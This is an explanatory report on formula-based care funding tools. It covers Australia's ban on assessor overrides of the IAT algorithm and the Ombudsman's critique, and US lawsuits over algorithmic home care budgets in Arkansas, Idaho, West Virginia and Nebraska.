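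A rule can also lean towards approval without going that far. Under the guidance, a team using the Decision Support Tool should choose the higher of two ratings if it can't agree between them. This helps people in borderline cases and takes almost no extra time, but the additional approvals cost money.

### How a formal power can be empty

Professionals who are allowed to change a tool's result may still almost never do so, partly because of the paperwork. An assessor may have to write a page of justification to reject the result, but she needs to write nothing more to accept it. If her employer's target counts only completed assessments, spending an hour on that page makes the target harder to meet. Requiring written reasons for every decision, including acceptances, would remove this imbalance but slow down the many cases that nobody disputes.

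Time limits favour whatever happens by default. In continuing healthcare, the default is the team's recommendation. The framework expects boards to respond within two working days, which leaves little time to build an exceptional case for rejecting it. A two-day limit on challenging an algorithm's result would instead favour the algorithm, because the assessor would have little time to build a case against it. The framework also expects most cases to take no more than 28 days. It accepts delays for good reasons, and a team may need more time if, for example, it has to ask a care provider to keep a detailed diary.

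Budget pressure can have the same effect even when the rules never mention it. A panel may be free to exceed an indicative budget but learn that its managers dislike it doing so. To prevent this, the framework keeps finance officers out of eligibility decisions and bars boards from using their checks for financial control. Out-of-date prices are another problem. Imosphere supplies these systems, and its *What makes a good RAS?* (2026) acknowledges that some councils have left rates unchanged for so long that practitioners stopped trusting the figures. If a formula assumes £20 an hour and local agencies charge £25, everyone's indicative budget is a fifth too small, and staff have to argue for an increase in every case or leave most people underfunded.

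Monitoring is the hardest of these pressures to judge, because an agency needs some way to find assessors who override carelessly or favour certain clients. But differences in override rates based on small numbers mostly reflect chance. Suppose every assessor sees 20 people a month and rightly overrides the tool in 10% of cases on average. If a manager questions anyone whose rate reaches 20% in a month, chance alone will flag about 13% of these equally good assessors each month, and about four in five at least once a year. Many would learn to override less. Under the framework, boards can review the pattern of a team's recommendations, but only separately from decisions about individual people. A manager could apply the same separation to overrides by reading a sample of the written reasons, including some from assessors who never override.

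## Why did Australia stop aged care assessors overriding the result, and what followed?

Australian assessors could previously override the IAT's funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing ended this for ongoing home support in a new edition of its assessment manual, issued on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. The department said the law required the change. Assessors, advocates and opposition politicians have fought it since, and the government has promised a limited remedy that should start in January 2027.

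### The trial and the advice

In February 2021, the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety recommended a single assessment process. The department built the IAT in response and began a three-month trial in April 2023. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments, mainly to supply data for refining the classification system. The department then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data was good enough for that purpose.

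Taylor Fry checked whether the data was complete, reliable and free of bias, but did not check the model that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was building from it. The opinion in its review, which the department later released, was mainly about a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". The consultants gave weight to the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision, and called this a limitation of their opinion. Their scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person from the decision. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

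The review neither supports nor opposes a ban on overrides, because the department had not asked about one. The consultants understood that substantial testing would come first and that the results would help decide how much responsibility a person kept. When they wrote, the role of human decision-makers was apparently still undecided. This was before July 2024, when the department planned to start using the new classification in the old home care programmes.

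Senators later learned at an estimates hearing, where they question officials about spending, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, according to the Aged Care Guide, a consumer website. The department points to the 2023 trial and to the 200,000 or more assessments from 2024–25. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In 2023 assessors tried out the questions, and their answers helped to build the algorithm, so those answers can't also serve as an independent test of it. The department says it used the later assessments to inform changes to the algorithm. They could also have provided a test if someone had compared each person's calculated level with the level an assessor would have chosen.

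### When did the government decide?

Officials told senators that the decision to end overrides was made before the 2024–25 budget of May 2024. However, guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to override the result, and the ban did not reach them until the end of that October.

The most likely explanation is that ministers settled the policy before officials had worked out its legal consequences. The old home care programme ran under the old Act until November 2025. Guidance that allowed overrides in May 2025 may have described that system, while the government already intended the algorithm to set levels under the next one. The minister made the rules containing the new criteria in September 2025, and they took effect with the new Act on 1 November.

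Emails from October 2025 suggest that officials were still working through the details two weeks before the launch. On 14 October a senior official circulated "dot points on override", saying that classification decisions must follow the criteria in the rules. On 19 and 20 October staff exchanged comments on example scenarios from the team that handles decision reviews. One official thought that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", probably a reference to whether a delegate had the legal power to depart from the algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing redacted the scenarios and the legal advice when it released the emails, so the public can't tell which situations worried its staff.

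A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, refers to other released emails in which officials told the minister, Sam Rae, about the ban on overrides three days before it began. The petition is campaign material and deserves some caution, but the timing it gives fits the department's own papers. Those papers include a script for phoning every assessment organisation on the eve of the new Act. The script said the manual had "clarified" when assessors could override, while a question-and-answer sheet for the same calls put it more bluntly, in a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department scheduled its meeting with the organisations' operational managers for the following week, after the new rule had started.

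Assessors kept the override for a few listed situations. They could still use it to recommend restorative care (short-term help to regain function), end-of-life care, or transition care after a hospital stay. They could also use it to recommend residential care if they did not also recommend ongoing home support. But the department told them not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. Joan fits none of the exceptions because she wants to stay in her own home with a bigger budget.

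The department also made no exception for First Nations people. It suggested that assessors use the culturally appropriate tests in the IAT, such as the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, which tests memory and thinking. These tests should reduce input errors, because a test designed for someone's language and way of life is less likely to misjudge their memory. They would not help if the answers were accurate but the scoring rule handled the person's circumstances badly.

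### The department's reasons

The legal argument is that, under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, a delegate's classification decision must follow the criteria in the rules, which are the score bands in section 81-10. Joan's scores put her at level 5, so a delegate who approved level 6 would be acting against the criteria. The department said its position was based on "clear legal guidance", and the Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no authority under current law to replace the result.

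That explains why staff had to stop on 1 November, but not why the government wanted rules without exceptions. The minister had made the rules less than two months earlier, and the government has amended them many times since. The department's summary of section 78 refers to "criteria, methods or procedures" in the rules. On its face, that wording could allow a procedure for departing from the scores in defined circumstances, although a lawyer might find obstacles elsewhere in the Act.

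The case for a ban must therefore rest on consistency and money. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that people with similar characteristics and needs will receive the same funding. This is true of people with identical scores but not always of people with similar ones. One point on the functional scale would move Joan from level 5 to level 8. HelloCare (2025), a trade news site, reported complaints that similar profiles were producing inconsistent results, as a rule with narrow bands and large jumps will do. Overrides could smooth out some of these jumps, but they could also bring back the older problem of two assessors giving the same person different amounts.

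Limited funding is a better reason to restrict overrides than to ban them. If assessors mostly raise levels, spending will grow or other people will wait longer. To limit this, a government could set aside a fixed sum each year for overrides and have a reviewer choose the strongest cases. Total spending would stay predictable, but the department would have to decide who deserves an exception, which is harder than applying a table.

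The department also had to tell its staff what would happen when an assessor disagreed with a result. It repeated its explanation of how the algorithm works and added that the client could ask for a reconsideration within 28 days. A delegate could request a correction within 42 days, but only if there was an error in the assessment. So if the assessment answers are right, Joan has to object herself, though she knows much less about the tool than her nurse does.

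### The critics' case

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had worked with the government. Open Forum says that the government removed human oversight against expert advice, and reports the "fury" of Lynda Henderson, a member of the tool's design group. Open Forum argues for using the algorithm only as a guide. Taylor Fry had a similar arrangement in mind when it judged the trial data. Providers and consumer advocates also complained about the process, and evidence at estimates supported them by showing that the department had consulted neither group before it removed the override.

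Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because clinical assessors can't give a different result even when they disagree with the algorithm, according to the Aged Care Guide. Robodebt was an automated scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, largely by averaging their yearly income across fortnights. A royal commission reported on it in 2023. The comparison is weaker on legality. Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the law prescribes the result that Joan's nurse objects to, so showing that the department followed its rules does not answer her objection.

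Funding depends on a person's current scores and stays the same until a reassessment, which is a particular worry for people with fast-changing conditions. Motor neurone disease, for example, destroys a person's ability to move, speak and breathe, often within a few years. An assessor who knows the disease can predict that a client who walks today may soon be unable to, but cannot raise the funding level to account for it. In April 2026 the patient organisation MND Australia welcomed the Ombudsman's investigation but warned that it might focus on complaints and miss the algorithm. Its chief executive, Clare Sullivan, said in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that for people with the disease the system was "not just flawed" but was causing harm.

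The person who started the Change.org petition has a partner with a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength. The partner was on level 3 of 4 under the old programme and was reassessed at level 3 of 8, which is worth about A$22,000 a year. The couple expected to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking. One account can't establish whether an assessor recorded something wrongly, the algorithm weighted it badly, or the level was right under the new criteria, but it shows how much an applicant can lose without any clinician choosing the result.

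The same petition cites a finding by the television programme *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already found they needed. Those deaths came before the ban on overrides and are evidence about the waiting list, since an assessor with full power to change levels could not have released a package sooner. Formal objections, which rose sharply after the launch, are stronger evidence for the algorithm's critics. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, gives figures from estimates of 989 review requests in five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25.

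In April 2026, after months of complaints, the department attributed wrong results to the people who enter the answers. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan thought this "missed the point". Her objection was reasonable because, although assessors can be responsible for input errors, the ban on overrides matters most when their answers are right. By then the dispute had spread beyond the opposition, and 21 federal politicians from different parties had signed an open letter calling on the government to restore human oversight.

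### How the department monitored overrides

The override button stayed in the software after the ban because assessors still needed it for the permitted pathways. The software prompts anyone using the button to give a reason. From 1 November 2025, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor the button's use regularly and raise any use outside the guidance with assessment organisations through contract management. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted.

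The contracts give assessment organisations a reason to take this monitoring seriously. By December 2024 the department had awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged care assessments, according to ANAO, the national auditor. An organisation that depends on such a contract will want its override numbers to look acceptable to the department, even if the department raises the matter gently. A manager would probably tell assessors not to use the override button unless the case was clearly on the list.

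Used this way, monitoring identifies staff who break the rule but provides little evidence of whether the rule works. When assessors could override a level and explain why, each override recorded a clinician's disagreement with the algorithm's result. Under the ban, an assessor who disagrees has to accept the level, and the data look the same as if she had agreed. The department said it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes and welcomed feedback by email. Outcome data can show how many people received each level, but the totals don't separate people assigned the right level from those assigned the wrong one.

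The department could have kept this information without allowing overrides. It could add a box for assessors to record the level they would have chosen. The department would have a much stronger defence if assessors agreed with the algorithm in 97 cases out of 100. If they agreed in only 70, or if their disagreements clustered around motor neurone disease, it would know which cases to examine.

Other checks missed the same problem. HelloCare reported in November 2025 that delegates review results for compliance with the law and that the department audits assessments from the paperwork. A delegate can confirm that Joan's scores lead to level 5 under the rules, and an auditor can confirm that someone completed every question, but neither has to check whether level 5 pays for the help she needs.

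### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman's main concern was that assessors can't change an automated decision even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission.

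One of these recommendations was that people affected by an automated decision should have a way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that the public should have access to the business rules and algorithms. Applicants for aged care can ask for a review, so the department seems to have fallen short mainly in explaining decisions and publishing the rules and algorithm. The other recommendation was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. A single department would not normally set one up for the whole government, so this failure is partly the government's. But the department could have arranged an independent audit of its own algorithm before it made the results binding.

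The department knew about the openness recommendation before the launch. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official discussed the recommendation's requirement for outside scrutiny and wrote that experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. Both descriptions can be right, because the official meant that experts could follow the algorithm's rules and equations if they had them, while the Ombudsman was concerned with people who didn't have them.

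In the same email, the official acknowledged that the rules set out the first two layers, functional independence and needs met, but not the regression equations behind the compounding factors. The official defended this as the approach the government also takes with the AN-ACC, the instrument that determines funding in residential care. But applicants cannot use equations that have not been published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the email and 20 days before the Ombudsman's report.

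The Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could reproduce a result from the release. This standard is sensible and simple to test. The department could publish 50 made-up assessments with their levels, and independent analysts could try to arrive at the same levels using the published material. Any failure would show which part was missing.

The department's response cited the 2023 trial and the later assessments as evidence for the tool. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. That objection is strongest for the ban on overrides, because participants in the 2023 trial could not have reported how it felt, or how often it went wrong, when nobody could change the result.

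The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so MND Australia's worry in April was at least partly justified. The finding that administration was unreasonable doesn't depend on an error rate, because an agency can act unreasonably by leaving itself no way to fix errors, however many there are. But the report doesn't establish what share of applicants the algorithm underfunds.

### Bills, promises and the planned pathway

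The first serious attempt to reverse the ban came in June 2026, with a bill by Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care. It would let assessors vary the result when their clinical judgement indicated it was inaccurate (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule the algorithm*, 2026). HelloCare (2026) reported later that month that the bill would also require decision notices to include an explanation of how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment.

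The right to reassessment could put a heavy load on the system. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of 524,000 a year during the first year of Support at Home, and one person in ten asked for another, assessors would have about 52,000 extra assessments to do. That is nearly half the number of people who were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. A narrower right, perhaps for people whose assessor would have recommended a higher level, would be easier to deliver, but the department would first need to identify those people.

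At the start of July, the government announced that it would change the law to allow human intervention in both funding level and priority when a result was "clearly incorrect". Ageing Australia, which represents providers, welcomed the concession in a media release and said that a machine or algorithm should not have the final say. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that the concession had failed to calm critics. They could reasonably take it as an acknowledgement that the tool produced wrong results, and the law had not yet changed.

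According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has since passed Ruston's bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The petition is a weak source for parliamentary procedure, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes independent MP Kate Chaney referring in September to a "Senate revolt". In late October, the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace a result.

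The Ombudsman recommended a version of the power that differed in ways that would matter to Joan. It would let the delegate substitute a decision when the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation, which in government language usually means neither accepting nor rejecting it, and pointed to its planned escalation process for complex cases.

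| Proposal | Who could change the level | When | Joan's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | The assessor | Clinical judgement indicates an inaccurate result | Her nurse could choose level 6 |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The delegate could choose level 6 after reading the nurse's reasons |
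| Government's escalation pathway | A reviewer | A complex case with exceptional circumstances | She might not qualify |

The bill makes full use of what the nurse saw during her visit, but it gives the power to thousands of people who may apply it differently. The Ombudsman's version fits the existing law better because the delegate already makes the legal decision. Only clinical delegates can approve a Support at Home level, so a clinician would normally hold the power, though one who had never met Joan. The phrase "best interests" may be too broad, because almost any older person would be better off with a larger budget, and a delegate who took it literally could justify raising nearly everyone's level.

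The government's wording has the opposite problem. An 82-year-old like Joan, who lives alone and has had two falls, is not an exceptional case in aged care, so a reviewer could agree with her nurse that level 6 would be better and still turn her down. If reviewers read the phrase strictly, the pathway will mostly help people who have rare conditions or whose assessments contain very large errors, and mistakes of one level will stand.

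The number of referrals will put pressure on the reviewers. If assessors referred 1% of cases at the 2024–25 rate, the reviewers would receive about 5,200 a year, or 100 a week. For each case, an assessor would have to write an explanation and a reviewer would have to reconsider the person's whole situation. If the government hires too few reviewers, another queue could form, or assessors could come to an informal understanding that they should refer hardly anyone.

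Chaney responded with her own bill, which would apply to every federal agency. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions and to provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, along with a fast right to review. She said that over 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Her office consulted constituents in Curtin, a single electorate in Perth, so the figure may not hold for the country. The bill avoids the argument about whether the IAT counts as artificial intelligence. A Senate inquiry into AI had already observed, in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, that automated decision systems can raise the same concerns about bias, error and accountability without using AI.

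Meanwhile a Senate inquiry was examining the whole programme. Its terms of reference, in the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program*, include prices, hardship assistance and the effects on hospitals and remote areas. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the sector's independent watchdog, told the inquiry that "flaws" in the IAT were among several features that too often accelerated older people's decline. The *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) also lists long waits, co-payments, rising prices and too much reliance on hardship processes. A person who goes without care may be affected by several of these at once. Joan, for example, might get the right level and still be unable to afford her share of the cost.

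The committee's interim report in late November 2026 recommended that the government review how much older people pay towards Support at Home and that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The override recommendation goes further than the exceptional-circumstances route that the government expects to open in January 2027.

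The government has also announced an independent review of the algorithms for funding levels and priority. It expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could supply the accuracy figures the Ombudsman did not produce, if it compares a large sample of results with levels clinicians set independently. But the escalation pathway is due to open first, so the pathway's reviewers will probably have to decide which cases are exceptional before anyone knows how often the algorithm gets ordinary cases wrong.

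## What happened when US states let formulas set home care hours and budgets?

Critics of the IAT have fought it mostly in parliament and the press. In the United States, people who lost hours or funding sued, and the lawsuits forced agencies to hand over data and officials to answer questions under oath. The public therefore knows a good deal about how the tools in Arkansas and Idaho went wrong. Arkansas used a fixed sorting rule and Idaho used a statistical formula, neither of which involved machine learning.

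### Arkansas: 280 questions and 23 groups

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Lecher (2018) reported that she moved to Arkansas in 2008 and joined a Medicaid programme in which an assessor decided how often a caretaker should visit. For years she had eight hours of help a day. In 2016 an assessor arrived with a laptop, typed in her answers and told her she would get about four. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, when Dobbs protested, the assessor apologised but said that was what the computer showed.

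Arkansas had changed its system in two steps. Until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and chose the hours, up to 56 a week for adults with physical disabilities, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who later sued the state. Dobbs's eight hours a day equaled that maximum. In 2013 the state introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. In January 2016 the state began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set the hours instead. The longer questionnaire had been in use for almost three years by then, so the new questions alone can't explain the cuts of 2016.

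RUGs come from interRAI, an international network of researchers that designs care assessments. The method sorts people into 23 groups based on certain diagnoses, symptoms and treatments, and on how much help they need with everyday tasks. The state gives each group a number of hours. As with the IAT, one answer near a boundary can make a large difference. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, gave the example of a point for having had a fever in the past three days, in a news report quoted in Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions*. He was arguing one side of a lawsuit, but the example is fair, because a fever just before the visit is poor evidence of how much help someone will need getting out of bed for the next year.

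Arkansas had reasons for the change. Federal Medicaid officials approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Nurses working from 30 questions may well have given similar people different amounts. But an objective tool need not be binding. English councils also start from a formula, but their panels can exceed its figure.

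Some of the cuts came from mistakes in the software. The Markup (2020) reported that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The state's critics discovered these errors only during the litigation. A nurse with the power to set hours might not have found the faulty code either, but she could have seen that four hours was too little for Dobbs and given her more.

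### The Ledgerwood rulings

Seven people in the programme sued in January 2017, alleging that the switch from nurses to the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, enough to take someone from 56 hours a week to about 32. Within two weeks a judge temporarily barred the state from reassessing them and reducing their hours under RUGs. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order later in 2017, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. It agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs would probably win.

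The Supreme Court also held that the seven did not have to go through the agency's appeals before suing. This was valuable because an appeal about one person's answers is unlikely to uncover a mistake in the code. But the temporary order protected only those seven, and everyone else in the programme stayed under RUGs for another 15 months.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it adopted the method properly. Arkansas must notify the public of a proposed rule before adopting it, and Griffen found that the notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The short title on the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement* from the same rule-making lists plan amendments, case management, personal care and "ARChoices-New-15", but does not indicate that nurses would lose the power to set hours.

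The statewide ban had little time to help anyone. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department proposed an emergency rule and a legislative committee approved it the same week. The plaintiffs returned to court and won a contempt order against the department, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 2019. In a dissent, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's order and had offered no evidence of an emergency. He also noted that the department had not said whether it had asked federal officials about using another method, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

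In 2019, Arkansas replaced RUGs in this programme with written task and hour standards, which allot time to individual tasks such as bathing and dressing. Someone who thinks their hours are too low can at least see which task the state has undercounted. The rulings did not require this change, since they were about how the state had adopted RUGs, not whether RUGs gave people enough care.

### Idaho: a formula built on 733 records

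Idaho's tool sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who gets Medicaid services at home or in the community. An assessor interviews the person and usually a guardian or relative, then fills in a form of about six pages. The software starts from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before it counted her other answers.

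These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the main ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The dispute began in July 2011, when the state changed the formula's weights, variables and constant. Many people's budgets fell, and their notices gave the new amount but no reason, according to Midpage (2015), a case-summary site.

To set the amounts, the state ran a regression on assessment answers from 2009 and 2010 and what Medicaid had paid for the same people. It started with records for 3,512 participants and lost most of them:

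| Reason for dropping records | Records lost | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong | about 1,300 | about 2,210 |
| Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems | 643 | about 1,570 |
| Incomplete or unbelievable entries, or incomplete payment totals | about 570 | 998 |
| Missing assessment answers | 265 | 733 |

One of the unbelievable entries was a budget of $24 million. The court wrote that the state had left 66% of the original sample unused, but that figure seems to exclude the first 1,300 records. Counting all 3,512, the state left about 79% unused.

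The state replied that 733 records were still enough for statistically sound results. That might be true if the losses were random, because a random fifth of the participants would resemble the rest. But the state's own analyst found that the area around Caldwell had far too few records, which he attributed to a change in how its offices kept data. If care cost more there, or if people with complicated needs were more likely to have incomplete files, the formula would set some budgets too low, and a larger sample with the same gaps would not help. Judge B. Lynn Winmill reasoned that so many known errors suggested that there were others nobody had found, and that the state had poor quality control.

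### What the Idaho court said about accuracy

Idaho's own officials expected the tool to set some people's budgets too low. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of the some 3,600 participants (540 people) might need more than their calculated budget, and the analyst put the figure at up to 10% (360 people). The state answered that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill was right to find this unconvincing, because money left over in one person's budget does not pay for anyone else's care.

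Participants could also ask for a reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the formula's figure, until the state abolished the process. Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with good reason to complain are more likely to ask, so that rate can't be applied to all budgets. But the state removed this check without knowing how often the formula was wrong. It had never counted how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formula each year although it knew it should. The lawsuit exposed the formula's problems but also delayed work on fixing them. The programme manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool and stopped on legal advice while the case continued.

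Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. Under the US Constitution, a state cannot take someone's property without due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to be heard. The federal appeals court for the western states held that participants had a property interest in their benefits, rejecting the state's argument that calculating a lower budget took nothing from anyone, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

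Even so, Winmill did not set a maximum error rate, and he wrote that he was not requiring perfection. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the formula and test it regularly. He also refused to rule that every budget cut would put people at serious risk of ending up in an institution, because the state may take its limited resources into account.

### What the court said about explanations and appeals

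The state drafted three versions of a notice to explain budget cuts, and the court rejected them all. The third had a single box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. An assessor might reduce the score for dressing because of something a care worker told her, then tick the box without explaining why. The participant would not know where the claim came from and so could not challenge it. Judge Winmill suggested separate boxes and a space for the explanation, which an assessor could fill in in perhaps a minute.

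Participants also needed to see how the assessor had scored them. Part of the assessment used a commercial test, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), and assessors copied its scores by hand from more than a dozen pages onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the questions and answers but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, because the publisher feared losing sales and wanted to stop people preparing for the test. Winmill accepted that these concerns were real but concluded that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed them, particularly as the state could release only the relevant pages and restrict their use.

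The appeal process had other faults. Program managers could raise a budget if the person needed more for "health and safety", a phrase that no law or regulation defined. One manager testified that she used her own judgement. Participants who lost were not told why. A hearing officer could uphold a decision or send it back but could not change a budget. Many participants also had nobody to help them, and the court counted 859 who had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. The manager told lawyers she was not aware of anything the state did to make sure that people without an advocate could appeal.

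Winmill ordered the state to define "health and safety" in writing, specify which documents would prove it, and give reasons when it refused an increase. Before confirming a cut, the state also had to find a competent person who had committed to helping the participant appeal. These orders covered both input errors and model errors, because a participant could now point to a wrong score or show that a correct score still left them unsafe.

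### The settlement and the secret manual

The two sides settled, and the court approved their agreement in January 2017. The state agreed to build a new budget tool, aiming to finish in about two years. Until then, participants could return to their budget from before the disputed tool if it was higher. Participants would also get copies of their SIB-R materials and clearer notices, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. People who already helped participants plan their services could represent them in appeals, and the state agreed to train and pay them for this work, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

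The state chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A) as its new tool after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared it with two others. In 2021 those lawyers asked for its user manual. The state was willing to share it, but the publisher refused. In August 2023 another judge in the case, Candy Dale, ruled that the state must either let participants see the manual when they appeal their budgets or find a different assessment (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants, quotes her conclusion that keeping it from them entirely "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to choose another tool.

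Nobody involved in the choice seems to have asked whether participants could read the manual. An agency could avoid this problem by making disclosure a condition of its contract with the publisher. The agency has much less bargaining power once it has spent years building a budget model around one company's questions.

The manual was only one cause of delay, as the state had already missed a court deadline of June 2022. Because Idaho had accepted pandemic funding, federal officials had asked it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The state chose to wait for that condition to expire instead of looking for money to run both or asking the court for an extension. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill found the state in contempt for this, though he called it a close decision because officials had made serious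 efforts to comply. He ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. By then he had also appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement.

The plaintiffs had asked for a more ambitious change. Until a new tool was ready, each person's budget would equal the cost of the services the state approved in their yearly plan, and people would get a calculated budget only if they chose one. Staff would have started from each person's needs and worked out the cost afterwards, so human judgement would have replaced the formula for almost everyone. Winmill refused, accepting the state's concerns that the change would need approval from federal officials and the legislature, could raise costs and create waiting lists, and would take as much work as introducing a new tool.

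In January 2026, Idaho was still looking for a replacement. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) says the health department had to go "back to square one". The paper attributes the 2022 delay to new concerns from the plaintiffs' lawyers and omits the state's own decision to wait, which was the main reason for the contempt finding.

The delay has also become an argument for cutting payments to care providers. Legislators had raised those payments in 2022, partly to fund services planned alongside the new tool. A 2026 bill would take back $21.8 million of that increase in the next financial year, News From The States reported. Its supporters say providers would still get rates 33% higher than four years earlier. Participants might keep their budgets but find fewer providers willing to work for the lower rates.

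### West Virginia and Nebraska

In a similar West Virginia case, *Michael T. v. Bowling* (2016), people with intellectual and developmental disabilities challenged budgets set by a contractor's proprietary algorithm. A federal judge granted them a preliminary injunction, largely because the state had no clear standards that participants could use to understand or contest their budgets. The injunction was meant to protect participants while the case continued, and it did not settle whether the algorithm's figures were too low.

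Nebraska is the most recent example, and it uses an interRAI assessment, as Arkansas did. Nicholas Bessey has developmental disabilities and lives in the community with Medicaid support. After the state assessed him with the new system, it cut his yearly budget by about 35%, from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19. His lawyers say in Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026) that his condition had not improved. Their court filing, *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), alleges that the notice he received gave no dollar amount and told him that his level "has not changed".

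Bessey's side pointed out wrong answers in nine areas, including his health conditions, medications and need for help with meals. The state's order rejecting his appeal, quoted in the filing, dismissed these errors because he had not shown that correcting any of them would change his funding. But according to the petition, the state has never published how it converts answers into funding levels. If so, Bessey could find the errors but could not show that they affected his funding. The state could have checked by correcting the answers and running the calculation again.

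Bessey's lawyers want the court to restore his budget and stop the state from using the system until it adopts proper rules. They also ask that people whose funding rose under interRAI keep the increase. Letting them do so would be fair to those who have arranged their care around the money, but expensive, because the state would pay for the new system's increases without the savings from its cuts.

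Political pressure may change the system before the court does. In August 2026 the state hired the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal to review the assessment (Dunker, 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). The Disability Alliance of Nebraska argued that people with reduced funding should get help during the review (Reyes, 2026, *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives*). By the end of August the state had announced that it would invite proposals from vendors (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska DHHS announces a Request for Proposals*). In October the alliance asked the governor to replace two senior health officials (Reyes, 2026).

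### Is there a right to human judgement?

It is tempting to read these cases as a victory for professionals over formulas. The legal grounds are narrower than that:

| State | Main legal ground | Remedy | Could the state still use a binding formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Inadequate public notice of a new rule | No RUGs until the state adopts them properly | Yes, after proper notice |
| Idaho | Due process: unreliable tool, unexplained cuts, weak appeals | Testing, reasons, written standards and help with appeals | Yes, if the tool is sound and appeals can correct its errors |
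| West Virginia | Due process: no clear standards | Temporary protection from cuts | Probably, with clear standards |
| Nebraska (claims only) | Rule-making, notice and due process | The claimant wants his budget back and proper rules | Yes, once lawful rules exist |

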